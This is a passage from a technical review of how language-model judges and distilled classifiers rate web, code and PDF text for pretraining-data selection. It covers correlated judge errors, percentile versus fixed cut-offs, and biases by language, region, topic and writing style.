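The overall score averages all properties with equal weight. The propella-1 model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.779, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion, scored 0.729. The larger one agreed with Gemini 3 Pro more closely than Gemini 3 Flash and several much bigger open-weight models did. Those models received the full instructions, about 14,000 tokens long, while propella-1 received a summary of about 800. But unlike them, propella-1 had been trained on labels that several leading models produced with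 the full instructions, which taught it the conventions that a model like Gemini 3 Pro follows.

The 0.779 averages kappa for the eleven ordered properties with measures for the other six that don't correct for chance, so it is not itself a kappa. The average kappa must be at least (17 × 0.779 − 6) / 11, or 0.66, which is its value if the other six properties have perfect scores. A weak result on one property has little effect on the overall score, which would drop by only 0.03 if kappa for content quality fell from 0.8 to 0.3. Content length, which depends mainly on the number of words, counts as much as content quality. Idahl and colleagues describe their models as performing well on all of the properties.

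Propella-1's developers acknowledge that the model and its reference may share biases, since leading models supplied both the training and test labels. High agreement could then hide errors that human ratings would reveal. Such errors can spread to projects that use propella-1's labels. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic web pages, sorts its documents by a score from 0 to 132 that combines seven of these labels. Its developers call this a "convenience ranking" and say they did not calibrate it against human ratings.

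### The same order on different scales

Ali and colleagues tested Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-3.1-24B and Llama-3.3-70B against people, then compared the three models with one another. The models scored the same web pages for educational value, up to 500,000 in each of 35 languages, and their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.83. The distilled raters trained on those scores agreed more closely, with correlations above 0.87. Part of this increase may come from the embedding model that all three raters share. If the embedding misses some feature of a page, none of their scores can reflect it.

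However, the judges used the scale differently. Gemma gave the highest scores, and the rater trained on them also tended to score high. Llama gave more pages a score of at least 3 than Mistral did, but the rater trained on Mistral's scores gave higher scores on average than the one trained on Llama's. A cut-off that suits a judge may therefore not suit the rater trained on its scores.

The choice of statistic can decide which judge a team picks. Gemma ranked the human-rated pages better than the other models did, but it tended to score pages about a point too high, so its F1 score for matching people's scores exactly was among the worst. A team that chose its judge by F1 would have rejected it.

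If one rater scores every page a point higher than another, a fixed cut-off keeps more pages with the higher scores, while a percentile cut-off keeps the same pages with either set of scores. For this reason, Ali and colleagues argue that a fixed cut-off such as 3 is not generally valid without extensive experiments to support it. They set a separate cut-off for each of three raters, at the 60th or 70th percentile of that rater's scores, and kept a page only if it passed all three.

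Selecting pages by percentile corrects for one rater giving higher scores than another, but not for the two ranking pages differently. Differences in ranking matter more as the selection becomes stricter. If two raters' scores are normally distributed and have a rank correlation of 0.87, about 77% of the pages in one rater's top 30% are also in the other's. For the top 10%, the overlap falls to about 66%, so about a third of the selected pages could depend on which rater the developer used.

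A percentile cut-off also fixes how much text is kept, whatever its quality. Keeping the top 30% of a collection made up entirely of spam would still keep spam, while a fixed score cut-off with a written description might reject all of it. A developer who uses percentiles should therefore read some of the pages just above the cut-off.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

The three judges in Ali's study agreed with one another (0.83) more than they agreed with people (about 0.70). Human inconsistency explains part of the gap, since even a perfect judge would have had a correlation of only about 0.91 with the human scores. A rough calculation shows whether it explains all of it:

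1. Dividing 0.70 by 0.91 gives 0.77, which estimates how well a judge matches the view that the human raters had in common.
2. If two judges had nothing in common beyond that view, their correlation with each other would be 0.77 × 0.77, or 0.59.
3. The actual correlation was 0.83, so the judges seem to share ideas about educational value that the people did not.

The two figures come from different documents. People rated 511 pages spread across the scale, while the judges' agreement comes from an ordinary sample. A spread-out sample usually raises correlations, so the gap would probably be wider if both figures came from the same pages. A similar calculation for Essential AI's labels gave no sign of shared conventions, but those labels included subject matter and document type, which leave less room for interpretation than educational value does.

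The shared ideas may be right. Most of Ali's human raters were computer scientists, and teachers might have agreed with the models on some pages. But agreement among the three judges is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated raters would be.

A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured shared errors directly on another task, using multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

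The team also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to rating web pages. They rated 450 of the pairs of résumés and job descriptions themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure overstates how often the models err together, because when a researcher rates a pair too low, both models appear to have rated it too high. If people's ratings were as noisy as the models', the measured errors of two models would have a correlation of 0.5 even if their actual errors were independent.

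Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the reference for grading others. The reference model made less accurate models seem better than they were, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It made more accurate models seem worse. The effect was strongest for models from its own company. A reference model may therefore be a poor guide for choosing between judges about as good as itself.

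Shared errors also reduce what a developer gains by asking several judges. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to language models that judged which of two chatbot answers was better. One panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to no more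 than 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

Mistakes in the reference labels could explain some of the high correlation among the strongest models. If a label is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked as making the same error. A model with 92% accuracy has few other errors, so even a small share of wrong labels would make up a large share of its recorded errors. Hossain and colleagues showed that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation for their small models, but those models were already wrong much more often.

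*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) largely avoids this problem by comparing the models' answers with the majority answer of 100 people on each item. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the main data set, they were worth 2.2 independent votes, and their majority verdict was no more accurate than the best single model. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, compared with the more than 99.9% expected if their errors had been independent.

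On 51 of the 1,000 items, all nine models disagreed with the human majority. In about half of the errors on these items, the model wrongly chose "contradiction", which suggests that the models shared a convention about what counts as one. Models that rate documents could share a similar convention about "polished" prose or "obscure" facts, and a majority vote would not correct it. Models' forecasting errors are also correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while those of human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

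Combining models that differ in strength can reduce the errors they share. In Hossain's study, the errors of a leading model and a small open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07. A panel of six leading and five small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, twice as many as the six leading models alone. However, the panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok, because the small models' weaker judgement outweighed the benefit of their independence.

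### How little the selections of quality filters overlap

Models that agree closely when rating the same pages for one criterion can still produce very different corpora when developers ask them for different things. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared the documents rated highly by two widely used filters, the distilled rater behind FineWeb-Edu and the DCLM classifier, which learned to recognise text resembling instructions for chatbots and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Only 368 websites were among the 1,000 largest sources of highly rated documents for both filters, though that is far more than chance would produce.

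According to *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), FineWeb-Edu's filter favours sites such as Britannica, Wikisource and the science news site Phys.org, while DCLM's favours Reddit, Stack Exchange and Physics Forums. These preferences help explain the small overlap between the two selections. They follow from how the developers built the filters, so the small overlap shows that the filters measure different properties, both called "high quality", and is not evidence that either filter is unreliable. Developers sometimes combine the two selections for this reason, as *SmolLM2* (2025) did with 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM.

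Comparing filters by their scores for whole websites shows only part of how well they agree on individual pages. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) ran ten filters on about three million pages from one crawl. Depending on the filter, 43% to 62% of the variation in scores was between websites, and the rest was between pages of the same site. Two filters could therefore favour the same site but choose different pages from it. Some filters also differed on whether English websites scored higher than those in other languages. DCLM's classifier gave websites in other languages a median score of 0.29 and English ones 0.0005, while the quality filter from Nemotron-CC rated English websites higher, at 0.49 against 0.37.

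Su and colleagues used the differences between filters to keep more text. They combined the DCLM classifier with two new raters for educational value, trained on scores from Mixtral 8x22B and Nemotron-340B. Each rater sorted the documents into 20 groups of equal size, and each document's final group was the highest that any of the three gave it. The final top group would have held 5% of the documents if all three raters had put the same ones in their top groups, and 15% if their top groups had not overlapped at all. It held 12.6% of the tokens, which suggests that the raters often put different pages in their top groups, although the share of documents could differ because highly rated pages may be longer than average.

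This rule accepts a page if any one of the three raters approves it, whereas Ali's required all three to approve. One rater's mistake can therefore let a bad page in, a risk that makes sense for a developer who is short of text. Under Ali's rule, one mistake can keep a good page out, which matters less to a developer who has more than enough text. Neither rule protects against an error that all three raters share.

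Idahl and colleagues later used propella-1 to check 10,000 documents from each of the five quality levels in Nemotron-CC. On average, it rated documents in the higher levels as better written and denser in information, so two quite different rating systems broadly agreed. But propella-1 labelled some documents in the top level as marketing, thin in information or incomplete. A document needs a high score from only one of the three Nemotron-CC raters to reach that level, and none of those raters was trained to detect advertising.

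## How ratings behave on code, forum posts, papers and other languages

Another way to check a rater is to run it over a large corpus and see which texts it rates highest and lowest. Wettig and colleagues did this in 2024 with QuRating's distilled rater and a corpus of 260 billion tokens. About three quarters of the tokens came from ordinary web pages, and the rest from arXiv (scientific papers), books, GitHub (code), Wikipedia and Stack Exchange (question-and-answer forums).

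The table gives the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile for each of these five sources. A rating of 0 is the corpus average, and a rating of 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Source | Writing style | Facts and trivia | Educational value | Required expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | −0.80 to 2.10 | −1.69 to 1.83 | −1.46 to 1.71 | −1.17 to 1.52 |
| Wikipedia | −1.32 to 1.05 | −1.16 to 1.96 | −1.65 to 0.99 | −1.08 to 1.03 |
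| arXiv | −1.17 to 0.91 | −1.63 to 1.04 | −0.85 to 1.43 | 0.46 to 2.51 |
| Stack Exchange | −2.36 to −0.23 | −2.22 to −0.06 | −2.23 to 1.02 | −1.66 to 1.13 |
| GitHub | −2.28 to −0.80 | −2.19 to −0.47 | −2.06 to 0.34 | −1.48 to 1.07 |

The sources mostly rank as expected, with books rated highest for writing style, scientific papers for required expertise, and part of Wikipedia especially rich in facts. But ratings vary widely within every source. More than 70% of the Wikipedia text falls below the corpus average for educational value, and the best books rate nearly as high for facts as the best Wikipedia text. Wettig and colleagues conclude that selecting whole sources would be a poor way to choose data, since every source contributed to the 5% of documents with the highest educational value.

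Ratings vary within a source partly because the team split the text into pieces of 1,024 tokens, so a book's chapters and endnotes have separate ratings. The book extract at the 5th percentile for style is a list of medical references, and the arXiv extract at the same percentile is a table in LaTeX, the typesetting code many scientists use for papers. These low ratings don't mean that the book or the paper is badly written.

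The team also sorted the ordinary web pages into 25 clusters by vocabulary. Clusters about cell biology and about climate and energy rated high on expertise, educational value and facts, and a cluster about books and authors rated high on style. Ratings varied widely within almost every cluster.

### Comments in code and explanations in forum posts

For each source and criterion, Wettig and colleagues published one randomly chosen extract at each of four percentiles. These are the lowest and highest extracts from GitHub:

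| Criterion | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Low-level Android code | A random-number generator in Python, with comments |
| Facts and trivia | C# code that sets up menu items | Instructions for connecting a program to a hotel booking service |
| Educational value | The layout file for a mock-up of a website | A tutorial on handling text in Ruby, written in Portuguese |
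| Required expertise | A stylesheet, which sets a website's fonts and margins | Definitions for a driver that moves data inside an embedded system |

All four extracts on the right are mostly prose or comments, the notes that programmers leave for human readers, while the extracts on the left contain little explanatory text. This makes sense for writing style, because comments are the only ordinary writing in most program files, but it could lead to mistakes for required expertise, since code is usually harder to understand without comments. The stylesheet and the driver are in the right order, but the extract at the 70th percentile for expertise is just a list of the components that a Java program imports, with many unfamiliar names but nothing difficult.

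Forum posts show a similar pattern. The lower-rated extracts from Stack Exchange include server logs, markup and stack traces (lists of what a program was doing when it failed). The higher-rated ones mix prose with code or formulas, such as a question about when to double the stakes in backgammon and a guide to statistical tests in the programming language R.

The ratings for expertise are again the most doubtful. The extracts at the 5th and 30th percentiles are crash reports, full of memory addresses and error codes that most people couldn't interpret. QuRating's prompt defines the criterion as the expertise needed to understand a text, so these reports arguably belong near the top. The ratings may instead reflect how advanced the ideas explained in a text are, and a crash report doesn't explain any. Wettig and colleagues describe the ratings of code as correlating with reasonable traits,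 but one extract per percentile is only suggestive evidence.

### Pairs that the judge could not decide

The judge's original comparisons give firmer evidence because they cover about 10,000 pairs from each of these sources and about 125,000 from ordinary web pages. Both texts in a pair came from the same source. The table shows how many pairs had a confidence margin of at least 50%, meaning that GPT-3.5-turbo chose the same text in at least three quarters of its answers.

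| Source | Writing style | Facts and trivia | Educational value | Required expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 77% | 71% | 74% | 77% |
| Books | 70% | 72% | 74% | 72% |
| Wikipedia (English) | 70% | 63% | 73% | 71% |
| arXiv | 48% | 48% | 60% | 54% |
| Stack Exchange | 48% | 44% | 67% | 66% |
| GitHub | 27% | 28% | 70% | 62% |

GPT-3.5-turbo reached a clear decision about educational value almost as often on GitHub files as on web pages, so it could evidently compare code. It had trouble comparing writing style and facts, probably because those questions suit code poorly. For example, the question of which text has a "more polished and beautiful writing style" has no good answer when both texts are lists of menu settings.

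A low percentage can also mean that the texts really are alike. Most scientific papers demand a lot of expertise, so arXiv unsurprisingly has the lowest share of clear decisions on that criterion. The figures do not show how often the judge was right to be undecided and how often it missed a difference that a person would have noticed.

The test of the distilled rater used only pairs that passed the 50% cut, which for writing style on GitHub is about a quarter of them. On those GitHub pairs, the rater agreed with the judge about style 94.5% of the time, nearly the same as the 95.1% on web pages from C4, a filtered part of Common Crawl. The 94.5% doesn't measure agreement on the other three quarters of GitHub pairs.

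A rough estimate for all GitHub pairs assumes that the rater matches the judge's slight preference half the time when the judge was undecided:

| Criterion | Pairs that pass the cut | Accuracy on those pairs | Estimated accuracy on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 27% | 94.5% | 62% |
| Facts and trivia | 28% | 96.1% | 63% |
| Educational value | 70% | 88.8% | 77% |
| Required expertise | 62% | 93.0% | 77% |

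The same calculation gives about 85% for writing style on web pages. Educational value has the lowest published accuracy of the four criteria on GitHub but ties for the highest estimate. A likely reason is that only the most obvious pairs were kept for style and facts, and those were easy to rate correctly.

The rater still gives every file a style score, even when the judge could not have distinguished that file's style from the style of other files. Wettig and colleagues kept each source's share of the corpus fixed when they selected training data, so GitHub files competed only with one another. Selecting among them by style therefore depended on comparisons that the judge mostly could not make.

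### Halo effect or real overlap

A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression influences its ratings of specific qualities, as when a teacher gives a neatly written essay extra marks for its argument. GPT-3.5-turbo's choices on the four criteria were correlated. Most of the correlations were between 0.45 and 0.55, but the one between writing style and required expertise was 0.29. If all the model's answers had been unanimous, a correlation of 0.5 would mean that two criteria favoured the same text in 75% of pairs, and 0.29 would mean just under 65%.

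Much of this overlap is probably real. A good encyclopedia article is better than a page of keywords on all four criteria, and a large web corpus contains many such pairs. The judge also rated each criterion in a separate prompt, so it could not repeat an earlier answer. A halo effect is still possible, because the same signs of a respectable page were present in every prompt.

The differences between sources are evidence against the judge basing all its ratings on a single general impression. Scientific papers rate far above average for expertise but only about average for style. GitHub and Wikipedia have similar top ratings for expertise, but GitHub rates far lower for style. If the judge had looked only for "good" text, the sources would have ranked in the same order on every criterion. A general impression could still have a weaker effect on ratings of texts from the same source, and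 Murugadoss's results on fluency suggest that a judge can rate its general impression instead of a specific quality.

*ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* measures overlap between its 12 categories with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when one label gives no information about another and 1 when each label determines the other. The average between categories was about 0.08, which the paper calls very weak dependence. However, this average is compatible with correlations as large as QuRating's, because two ratings with a correlation of 0.5 would score only about 0.07 if they were normally distributed and divided into five equal groups. The average also includes pairs of categories that have little to do with each other, such as subject matter and missing text.

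Having people rate the same pairs on the same criteria would measure a halo directly. If their answers also correlated at 0.5, like the judge's, the overlap would probably come from the texts, unless people share the halo. A correlation of only 0.2 would mean that most of the overlap comes from the judge.

### Separate prompts for code

Developers who rate collections of source code now often use prompts or raters made for code. For the data set Stack-Edu, *SmolLM2* adapted FineWeb-Edu's additive scale to each programming language. A Python file gets one point for being valid code and a second for dealing with practical concepts, even without comments. It gets a third for having good structure, some comments and key programming concepts, a fourth for resembling a school exercise or tutorial, and a fifth for being perfectly suited to teaching.

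This scale allows advanced subjects at the third point, such as deep learning for Python and asynchronous programming for JavaScript, whereas FineWeb-Edu's scale penalizes difficult pages from that point on. The code scale also explicitly requires comments, whereas QuRating's rater rewarded them without any instruction to do so.

Other projects rate something closer to writing style. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) used Llama-3.3-70B to score code from 1 to 10 on ten questions based on Google's Python style guide. The questions cover clear variable names, useful comments, formatting, error handling and dividing a program into single-purpose functions. None covers whether the program gives the right result. Several overlap, with two on comments, two on formatting and two on giving each function a clear responsibility. But a programmer could answer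 most of them by pointing to lines in the file, which is harder to do for "polished and beautiful".

*Seed-Coder* (2025) used one overall score from 0 to 10, with an explanation, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter rater to reproduce it. The team removed only about the lowest-rated 10% of files across 89 programming languages. This is a cautious use of a rough rating, since identifying broken or useless files requires less precision than finding the best ones.

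The preference for comments can persist in these newer pipelines. *Every Sample Matters* (2025) combined a rater trained on a stronger model's labels with other measures, including code statistics and project popularity. The files it kept had an unusually high proportion of comments. Because it used these filters together, the result does not show how much of this came from the rater.

A separate prompt for code does not guarantee that the ratings will usefully distinguish samples. In *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), GPT-4o scored the educational value of code samples from 1 to 5 and gave up to 90% of them a 1 or a 2. The study also estimated how much each sample influenced a model's performance on programming tasks, and samples with high and low influence had similar scores. This may mean only that educational value differs from usefulness for training,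 but so many samples tied that the scores could not have ranked most of them anyway.

Projects that rate the whole web tend to use one set of instructions for everything. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* applies the same 12 categories to pages about code as to all others. It tested this on 30 websites that people had confirmed were at least 90% about code. Its labels for computer science and software engineering covered 96.5% of the 330,934 pages from these sites, but 7.5% of the whole sample. A general judge can therefore recognise pages about code, although this is easier than rating them.

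The project also compared ratings on 2,017 random pages and 871 pages about science and technology. The table shows Cohen's kappa for the project's judge, Qwen2.5-32B, averaged over comparisons with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Category | Random pages | Science and technology pages |
|---|---|---|
| Education level | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning depth | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Technical correctness | 0.52 | 0.51 |
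| Average of all 12 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Technical subject matter by itself hardly reduced agreement. Agreement varied much more by criterion, and was far higher for education level than for correctness on both sets of pages. The reference labels also come from models, so the kappas measure agreement between models rather than accuracy.

Idahl and colleagues also use one rubric for web pages, PDFs and code, although they deliberately included code and mathematics in propella-1's training data. A single rubric keeps labels comparable across a mixed corpus, but a term such as "writing and presentation quality" then has to cover both an essay and a configuration file.

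### PDFs and the limits of a school-level scale

PDF files contain many of the reports, manuals and scientific papers on the web. *FinePDFs* (2025), from Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb, tested four prompts for rating PDFs. One repeated FineWeb-Edu's school-level scale almost word for word. A broader version gave the highest marks to advanced research and expert analysis. The third rated how much a document resembled instructions or questions with answers, and the fourth rated how cleanly software had extracted its text.

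The judge was Qwen3-235B, which Hugging Face chose partly because its scores were close to Claude Sonnet 4's on 10,000 samples. It rated about 300,000 samples with each prompt, and the team trained a small rater on each set of scores. Both scales run from 0 to 5 and are meant to measure educational value, but a cut-off of only 1.5 on the school-level scale removed 93.5% of the PDFs, while a cut-off of 3.5 on the broader scale removed 80.3%.

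A PDF can score low on the first scale without being a poor document, because the scale asks whether a text suits primary or grade school, and a research paper rarely does. But when the team trained small models on the selected documents, the school-level prompt gave the best results and the broader one barely improved on no filtering. Hugging Face suggests that its tests may explain this, because none of them measured graduate-level knowledge. The experiment therefore doesn't settle which prompt rates papers better.

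Ratings of PDFs also depend on the extraction software. A judge sees only the extracted text, so a broken equation or scattered letters can make a well-written paper look careless. Extraction can also make a page look better than it is. On about 0.1% of pages, most of them blank or filled with images, the software that read scanned documents invented fluent paragraphs, which a judge of writing style would have no reason to mark down. The team used another model to find these pages and removed them.

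A long document's rating can depend on which part is rated. Hugging Face's raters scored the first 2,048 tokens of each document. For documents of more than 10,000 characters, they also scored the last 2,048 tokens and kept the higher score. This keeps a dull title page from lowering a good report's score, but it favours long documents. If the two scores have the same true value and independent random errors, the higher one overstates that value by 0.56 of the errors' standard deviation on average. QuRating avoids this bias by averaging the ratings of consecutive excerpts.

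### Bias between languages

In QuRating, Wettig and colleagues prompted the judge to ignore the language of the texts, but they found that English Wikipedia articles still tended to get higher ratings than articles in other languages. The published Wikipedia extracts fit this pattern. Three of the four at the 95th percentile are in English, compared with one of the twelve at lower percentiles.

The team took the result as a sign that the judge's decisions needed correcting. But the distilled rater may have caused much of the bias, because it learned from GPT-3.5-turbo's judgements, which for Wikipedia covered only English articles. Some of the difference could also be real, since the articles were not translations of one another and the English ones may be more detailed on average.

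Studies that hold the content constant avoid this last problem, and one of them found a bias in the opposite direction. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) gave eight evaluators the same content in several languages. Some were prompted judges that scored from 1 to 5, and the others were reward models, which developers train to score a chatbot's answers. Scores differed between languages by about 0.4 to 0.5 points. Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew scored near the top and Western European languages near the bottom. The reward models gave English the lowest average score.

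If a developer applied one cut-off to every language, a shift of half a point would admit Hindi pages no better than rejected English ones. The judges may miss awkward phrasing in languages they handle less well, although the scores alone are not enough to establish this.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* measures differences in score levels, but judges can also change their verdicts between languages. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) cites a survey of 25 languages by Fu and Liu, who found a Fleiss' kappa (chance-corrected agreement for more than two raters) of only about 0.3 across languages. Chen and colleagues' experiment with Arabic and Spanish translations got a better result on pairwise comparisons, but many of those pairs may have been easy.

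Distilled raters can add their own bias. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extended FineWeb-Edu's English rater to many languages and tested it on web pages and artificial encyclopedia articles. The rater could still tell the two kinds of text apart in languages missing from its training data, but it gave text in those languages lower scores. Adding more training languages improved the results.

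Developers have responded in two ways. Idahl and colleagues added language-specific guidance to their rubric, such as to expect fewer, longer words in Turkish and Finnish, and to consider whether a Japanese or Korean text uses the appropriate level of politeness. Hugging Face extended its school-level rater to 70 languages and kept the top 10% of documents in each. A percentile cut-off within each language cancels a uniform shift in that language's scores, but it assumes that every language has the same share of documents worth keeping.

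*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) trained one rater on several languages together. This rater selected better training data in Chinese and Spanish than raters trained on each language alone. The study could not determine whether the rater had learned to recognise good content or only the formatting its good examples shared.

### Topics, occupations and regions

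A rater can also favour some groups of people within one language. Wettig and colleagues tested this on AboutMe, a set of 10 million web pages built by other researchers to study filters for English training data. It includes each website's topic and region, and its owner's occupation or social role. They selected 10% of the pages with each criterion, so a group that the ratings neither favoured nor disfavoured would keep about 10% of its pages.

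They made the selection twice, once with QuRating's usual random sampling, which favours higher-rated pages, and once by taking the top 10%. The table shows, for some of the groups, the share of pages that were kept.

| Criterion | Group | Random sampling | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Celebrants | 16% | 49% |
| Writing style | YouTubers | 8% | 4% |
| Facts and trivia | Postdoctoral fellows | 19% | 51% |
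| Facts and trivia | Manicurists | 6% | 1% |
| Educational value | Classroom teachers | 17% | 45% |
| Educational value | Bands | 6% | 1% |
| Required expertise | Postdoctoral fellows | 22% | 66% |
| Required expertise | Florists | 7% | 1% |

Many of these differences follow from the criteria. A researcher's page usually requires more expertise than a florist's, and pages about art and writing scored well on writing style. The result for teachers is less clear, because the rater sometimes wrongly rated pages about education as educational. Online shops and fashion sites scored poorly on nearly every criterion. Earlier filters also removed many shopping sites, and QuRating's random sampling was slightly more balanced overall than those filters.

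Selecting pages by facts or by expertise had the side effect of removing many pages by people in conventionally female roles, including beauty therapists, quilters and women who describe themselves as mothers. A quilter's page may contain plenty of specialised knowledge, but the results table cannot show whether the rater overlooked it or the pages were mostly advertisements.

The regional differences are harder to explain by the criteria. When the team sampled randomly by writing style, it kept 12% of pages from Southern European websites and 8% from Southern Asian ones. Taking the top 10% instead widened the gap to 20% against 5%. The rater may have penalised regional varieties of English, or the Southern Asian sample may have contained more company websites with standard sales text. Comparing pages on the same topic from both regions would help separate these explanations.

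## Experiments that expose the judges' errors

Inspecting a rated corpus can show that pages from one region or on one subject score higher, but not why. Experiments can test a cause by changing only one feature of a text or prompt. If that feature is irrelevant to the rating and the score still changes, the size of the change measures the error. Changing only one feature is difficult, and several of these experiments changed more than their designers intended.

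### Style taken for substance

Carefully edited pages tend to have better content than careless ones, so a rater that responds to an encyclopedic tone will often give a sensible score for the wrong reason. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested the effect of changing the tone but not the content. They had Qwen2.5-72B rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages, each in the style of a Wikipedia article. They told the model to keep all facts, names and dates, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. Three distilled raters for educational value then scored both versions. One was FineWeb-Edu's, and the other two were trained by Su and colleagues for Nemotron-CC, on scores from Mixtral and Nemotron.

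| Rater | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that rose from 2 or less to at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC (Mixtral) | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC (Nemotron) | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

These percentages come from the body of the paper, but its abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu's rater. Either figure is large for a filter that keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. The team also ran FineWeb-Edu's rater on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas. Mean scores rose in all 26, so the effect does not come from a few kinds of page.

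In one published example, a customer's notes on a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it scored 0.52. After they were rewritten in the third person under a heading, they scored 2.76. FineWeb-Edu rounds scores to whole numbers, so the rewritten review would have scored 3 and entered the corpus, although it contains nothing from a school curriculum. The score of an invitation to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79 after rewriting.

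Some of the average rise may be justified. FineWeb-Edu's scale gives higher scores for coherence and clear writing, and people often like machine-edited text too. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred the machine-edited abstract of a research paper, while 27% to 28% preferred each of the human-written and fully machine-written versions, though one group of participants accounted for most of the preference for machine editing. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that readers tended to rate machine-improved scientific text higher for clarity and excitement but preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases.

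The rewriting also changed more than tone. One rewritten page ends with a new sentence recommending it to educators, despite the instruction to add nothing. The published examples have headings that the originals lack. A language model wrote every rewritten page, so the experiment cannot separate a preference for encyclopedic style from a preference for a language model's prose. Having the same model also rewrite the pages in a chatty style would have helped to distinguish the two preferences.

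Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also checked whether the problem starts with the judge. They had three master's students score each of 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu prompt, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. They chose pages whose scores had shifted most after rewriting, so the gap might be unusual, but it is close to the average gap of 0.72 points between Llama 3 and people in Ali's study, which did not select pages this way.

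Both studies probably overstate the gap for ordinary pages, because they sampled roughly evenly across Llama's scores. High scores are rare on the web, so an even sample contains unusually many pages that Llama happened to overrate. The 0.77 also measures how lenient the judge is, not how it responds to style. The paper doesn't report human or Llama scores for the two versions of a page side by side, so it doesn't show how much of the rise people would consider justified, or whether the distilled raters learned their response to style from the judge.

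*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared judges with people more directly, using chatbot answers. It gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold type and lists. On 30 of these pairs, two people preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time, and the other four judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. So most of these judges were biased towards formatting, but the bias is not inevitable. It may be smaller on web pages, since extraction software often removes the formatting before a judge receives the text.

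### Topic taken for quality

Wettig and colleagues noticed that some pages with high ratings for educational value were about schools or universities but did not teach anything. They published examples but did not measure how common the error was. When they selected 10% of the AboutMe pages by educational value, they kept 15% of those about students and schools, though some of these pages may have deserved their ratings. They suggested that a better prompt or a stronger judge might help.

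A newer judge and a more detailed prompt have not eliminated the problem. One of Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's examples is a page that advertises a classroom activity on binary code. The page might be useful to teachers, since it tells them that the activity suits homework or a lesson without computers. But it doesn't explain binary code, so a language model would learn little about the subject from it. FineWeb-Edu's rater gave the original page 4.17, although a score of 4 is meant for something like a textbook chapter with exercises.

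This probably happens because topic and quality go together in natural data. Pages about lessons often contain lessons, so a rater that recognises the topic will reproduce most of the judge's scores. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied a related error, in which classifiers that should recognise style use content instead. They trained small classifiers to tell apart Bible translations, which express the same content in different styles, and varied how many verses the translations shared in the training data, from none to all.

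Liu and colleagues found that removing content cues hurt classifiers trained on texts with little shared content more than those trained on texts with much shared content. A classifier's internal representation also retained less information about content as this overlap increased. Random web pages share little content, and two that differ in style almost always differ in subject too. A rater for writing style trained on such pages could therefore learn which subjects tend to attract good writers. Adding several versions of the same text to the training data might prevent this, though Liu's experiment used translations of a single book and did not involve a judge's ratings.

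Another possible remedy is to split the criterion. For teaching children to read, Garrod and colleagues wrote separate criteria for texts that a child would read and texts that tell a teacher what to do, a distinction that the page on binary code blurred. They did not test whether the split reduces the error.

The six general criteria show how little a single score conveys. On 322 million pages that FineWeb-Edu's rater had already accepted, FineWeb-Edu's score correlated at only 0.04 with Garrod's ratings for engagement and 0.33 with those for suitability for secondary school. Including only accepted pages lowers any correlation, but among those pages a higher FineWeb-Edu score is almost no guide to whether a lesson is engaging.

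### Length and truncation

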